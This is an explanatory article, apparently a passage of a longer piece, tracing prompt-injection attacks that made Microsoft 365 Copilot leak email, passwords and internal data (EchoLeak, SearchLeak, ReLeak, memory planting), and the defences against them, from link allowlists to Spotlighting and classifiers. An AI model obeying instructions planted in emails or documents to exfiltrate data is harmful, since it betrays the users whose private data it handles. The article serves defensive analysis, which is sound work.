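None of this would have stopped the best-known later attacks on Copilot, which didn't use hidden characters. An attacker who needs no click has less reason to hide the data from the user but still needs a way to send it out, so Rehberger's advice about links has mattered more.

Two of the three conditions in Willison's test are hard to remove, because Copilot needs private data to be useful and any inbox receives untrusted text. The third is a way to send data out, which Embrace The Red describes as "the only part of this system that is realistically enforceable". The model can write a web address, but ordinary software controls whether it appears as a link and whether anything loads from it. That software can check the address against a list, and instructions in an attacker's email cannot stop the check.

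Because people want links, Google and OpenAI have compromised by letting their assistants automatically display or visit only addresses that a search engine has already indexed as public. An address that an assistant has just built from the contents of someone's email will not be in the index. Rehberger recommends this approach but warns that small amounts of data can still leak, and Bargury's attack needed to leak only a yes-or-no answer. In 2026 Rehberger doubted that Copilot had a similar check.

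Microsoft blocked images from outside addresses in 2023 and apparently stopped displaying links in 2024. Since then, researchers have published at least six more attacks that got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in which a single email could make Copilot leak internal data with no click from the user. Reddy and Gujral (2025) recount in *EchoLeak* that Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix in May, and the details came out on 11 June. By their account, Copilot was already removing external links from its answers, which fits what Rehberger had seen from outside in 2024, but the removal was incomplete.

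Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". Rehberger had demonstrated the theft of sales figures and login codes from the same product a year earlier, and nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against real victims, so the claim is wrong whether or not demonstrations count. Ravia (2025), writing for the discoverers in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, makes the narrower claim that it was the first to need no click. That is true of Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Bing Chat had leaked data without a click in 2023. Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

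Unlike Rehberger's attack, the later one on Copilot didn't require the victim to click anything. The victim also didn't need to ask about the attacker's email, because Copilot could retrieve it while answering another question. Rehberger had mentioned retrieval as a possible route in 2024, but his published example relied on the victim asking about the malicious message.

Rehberger found another way to extract data from Copilot in late 2025, using a new feature that displayed web pages inside its answers. In one demonstration, the user opened a shared Word document and typed only "hi there". Copilot then searched for an email, and the email's contents went to Rehberger's server. He also planted an instruction in Copilot's long-term memory that made it leak passwords from later conversations. Microsoft fixed the memory attack in December 2025 and the main flaw, CVE-2026-24299, in March 2026.

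Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) followed in June. Rehberger's 2024 attack released the data only when the user clicked at the end, so a suspicious user could still refuse. In SearchLeak, once the user had made the initial click, Copilot searched the mailbox and leaked what it found without any further action.

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks that begin with an email. The team that discovered EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, found them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the data left through images, through documents that Copilot created and through code that it ran. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code flaw, which it rated critical, on 17 September and the other two in mid-November. Cato knows of no affected customers.

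Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in saying so, but the record partly supports the conclusion. Microsoft closed each route for getting data out of Copilot after researchers reported it, but it also kept adding abilities, such as writing files and running code, and several of these created new routes.

Copilot appears in many programs, and a fix in one may not cover another. Embrace The Red found that the list of sites the browser could load material from differed between Copilot in Word, Excel and other places, and was often too permissive. Some entries seemed to belong to individual Microsoft employees. Rehberger concluded that these lists were not a reliable security boundary.

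### Asking before acting

Rehberger's advice to stop making tool calls automatically applied to more than the mailbox search. He pointed out on his blog, Embrace The Red, that an attacker who can trigger a search can probably trigger other actions too.

Products have moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. People pay for such agents to save themselves work, and an agent that asked about every step would save them little.

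These abilities also make automatic tool calls more dangerous than they were in 2024. At the time of EchoLeak, Copilot could not send email on its own, so an attacker had to extract data through the way Copilot displayed an answer. An agent that can send email can leak data without a link or image, so even a perfect filter on web addresses would not stop it from mailing a document to the wrong person.

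User approval works best for actions that are rare, serious and fully visible, such as paying a bill. Microsoft calls it potentially "very effective" against data theft but acknowledges that it makes products less convenient. Approval suits searches less well, because Copilot may need several to answer one question, and people who have to approve dozens of harmless searches a day will probably stop reading the requests.

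Rehberger has shown that planted instructions can take effect later in a conversation, when an action may seem to follow from something the user has just typed. Varonis advises users to report it if Copilot starts searching their email unprompted, but in a zero-click attack the data may already have been stolen by the time they notice.

A more selective rule would require an assistant to get approval only for actions the user didn't ask for. Rehberger proposes this for Copilot's memory. Copilot should save a fact automatically only if the user's own message clearly called for it, and otherwise just suggest saving it. In the 2024 attack, this rule would have required Copilot to get approval before searching for a second email, because the user had asked only for the key points of one.

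The software would then have to determine whether an action came from the user or from the email, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the two. Microsoft researchers have tried to solve this outside the model with FIDES, a system that uses information-flow control. It tracks where each piece of text came from and restricts what the assistant may do once untrusted text could have influenced it. This can work even if the model follows malicious instructions. It would be awkward in an office assistant, though, because many requests about an inbox involve mail from outsiders.

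### Microsoft's layers

Microsoft divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail even when the model behaves unpredictably.

One probabilistic defence is Spotlighting, in which the developer marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey any instructions inside it. The simplest version puts a random marker before and after the text. Another inserts a special symbol between all the words to remind the model throughout. A third encodes the whole text, for example in base64, so that it looks nothing like the user's request. The model can still obey instructions in the marked text, and some versions make its real task harder.

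Microsoft also uses Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injections in several languages, to check text before the model answers. Attackers can keep rewording a message until it passes. If a classifier had an independent 99% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker who sent 100 versions would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier, and according to Faisal, Microsoft's injection defences failed to stop any of the three ReLeak attacks. These cases show that a skilled attacker can get through, but we can't use them to estimate how often the defences work, because researchers publish the attempts that succeed. Microsoft has also looked for weaknesses through a public contest in which more than 800 people attacked such defences and produced over 370,000 prompts.

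Access limits are deterministic defences. A company can label sensitive files and set a policy that prevents Copilot from summarising them. A file that Copilot cannot read is safe from this kind of attack, whatever the attacker writes. But someone has to choose the right labels, and an automated email with a login code probably wouldn't have one. Blocking images and links from untrusted addresses is also deterministic, but it is guaranteed to stop leaks only through the routes Microsoft has blocked, and only if the block has no gaps.

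In July 2026 Microsoft added a defence at the start of the attack chain. Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender for Office 365, its email security service, would look for messages that try to manipulate AI assistants. The service treats these messages as phishing and automatically quarantines those it detects with the highest confidence. Microsoft planned to move the feature from preview to general release in early September, on by default for customers with a Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5 licence. The feature is roughly what Bargury had asked for in 2024.

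The screening might have stopped Rehberger's email, but it is another probabilistic defence. The announcement gives no detection rate and includes instructions for administrators on reporting harmless messages caught by mistake. Screening email also does not cover every route, since an attacker can share a document or, as in SearchLeak, send a link through a chat service. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, likewise argues that prompt filtering alone cannot close every route into an agent, and that controls outside the model are more reliable.

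### Where Rehberger and Microsoft still differ

Rehberger argues that prompt injection has no certain fix, so developers should work out the worst an assistant could do and limit its actions accordingly. Microsoft now takes nearly the same view. Its *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* tells developers to expect some attacks to succeed and to give agents only the privileges they need, for as short a time as possible. Microsoft also acknowledges that layered defences add cost and delay, and sometimes block legitimate work.

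Microsoft and Rehberger's main remaining disagreement is over what an assistant should be able to do by default. Microsoft says it blocks "known data exfiltration methods" and variants of the ones people report, so a new Copilot feature can leak data until someone finds the problem. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger argues that the software around the model should allow only a list of permitted actions. A new feature then could not contact outside servers until someone had approved it, which would slow down releases and break some harmless uses. The attacks since 2024 support his approach, at least for features that can load anything from outside the company or send anything out of it.

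Microsoft and Rehberger also differ on how much a company should be able to see after an attack. Microsoft's guidance recommends continuous monitoring, yet Microsoft turned on Copilot's long-term memory by default, and according to its documentation in April 2026, changes to that memory left no entries in the audit log. Rehberger called this indefensible for a feature that an outsider's text could alter. A company that suspected an attack could not have used the log to find out when a memory had been planted.
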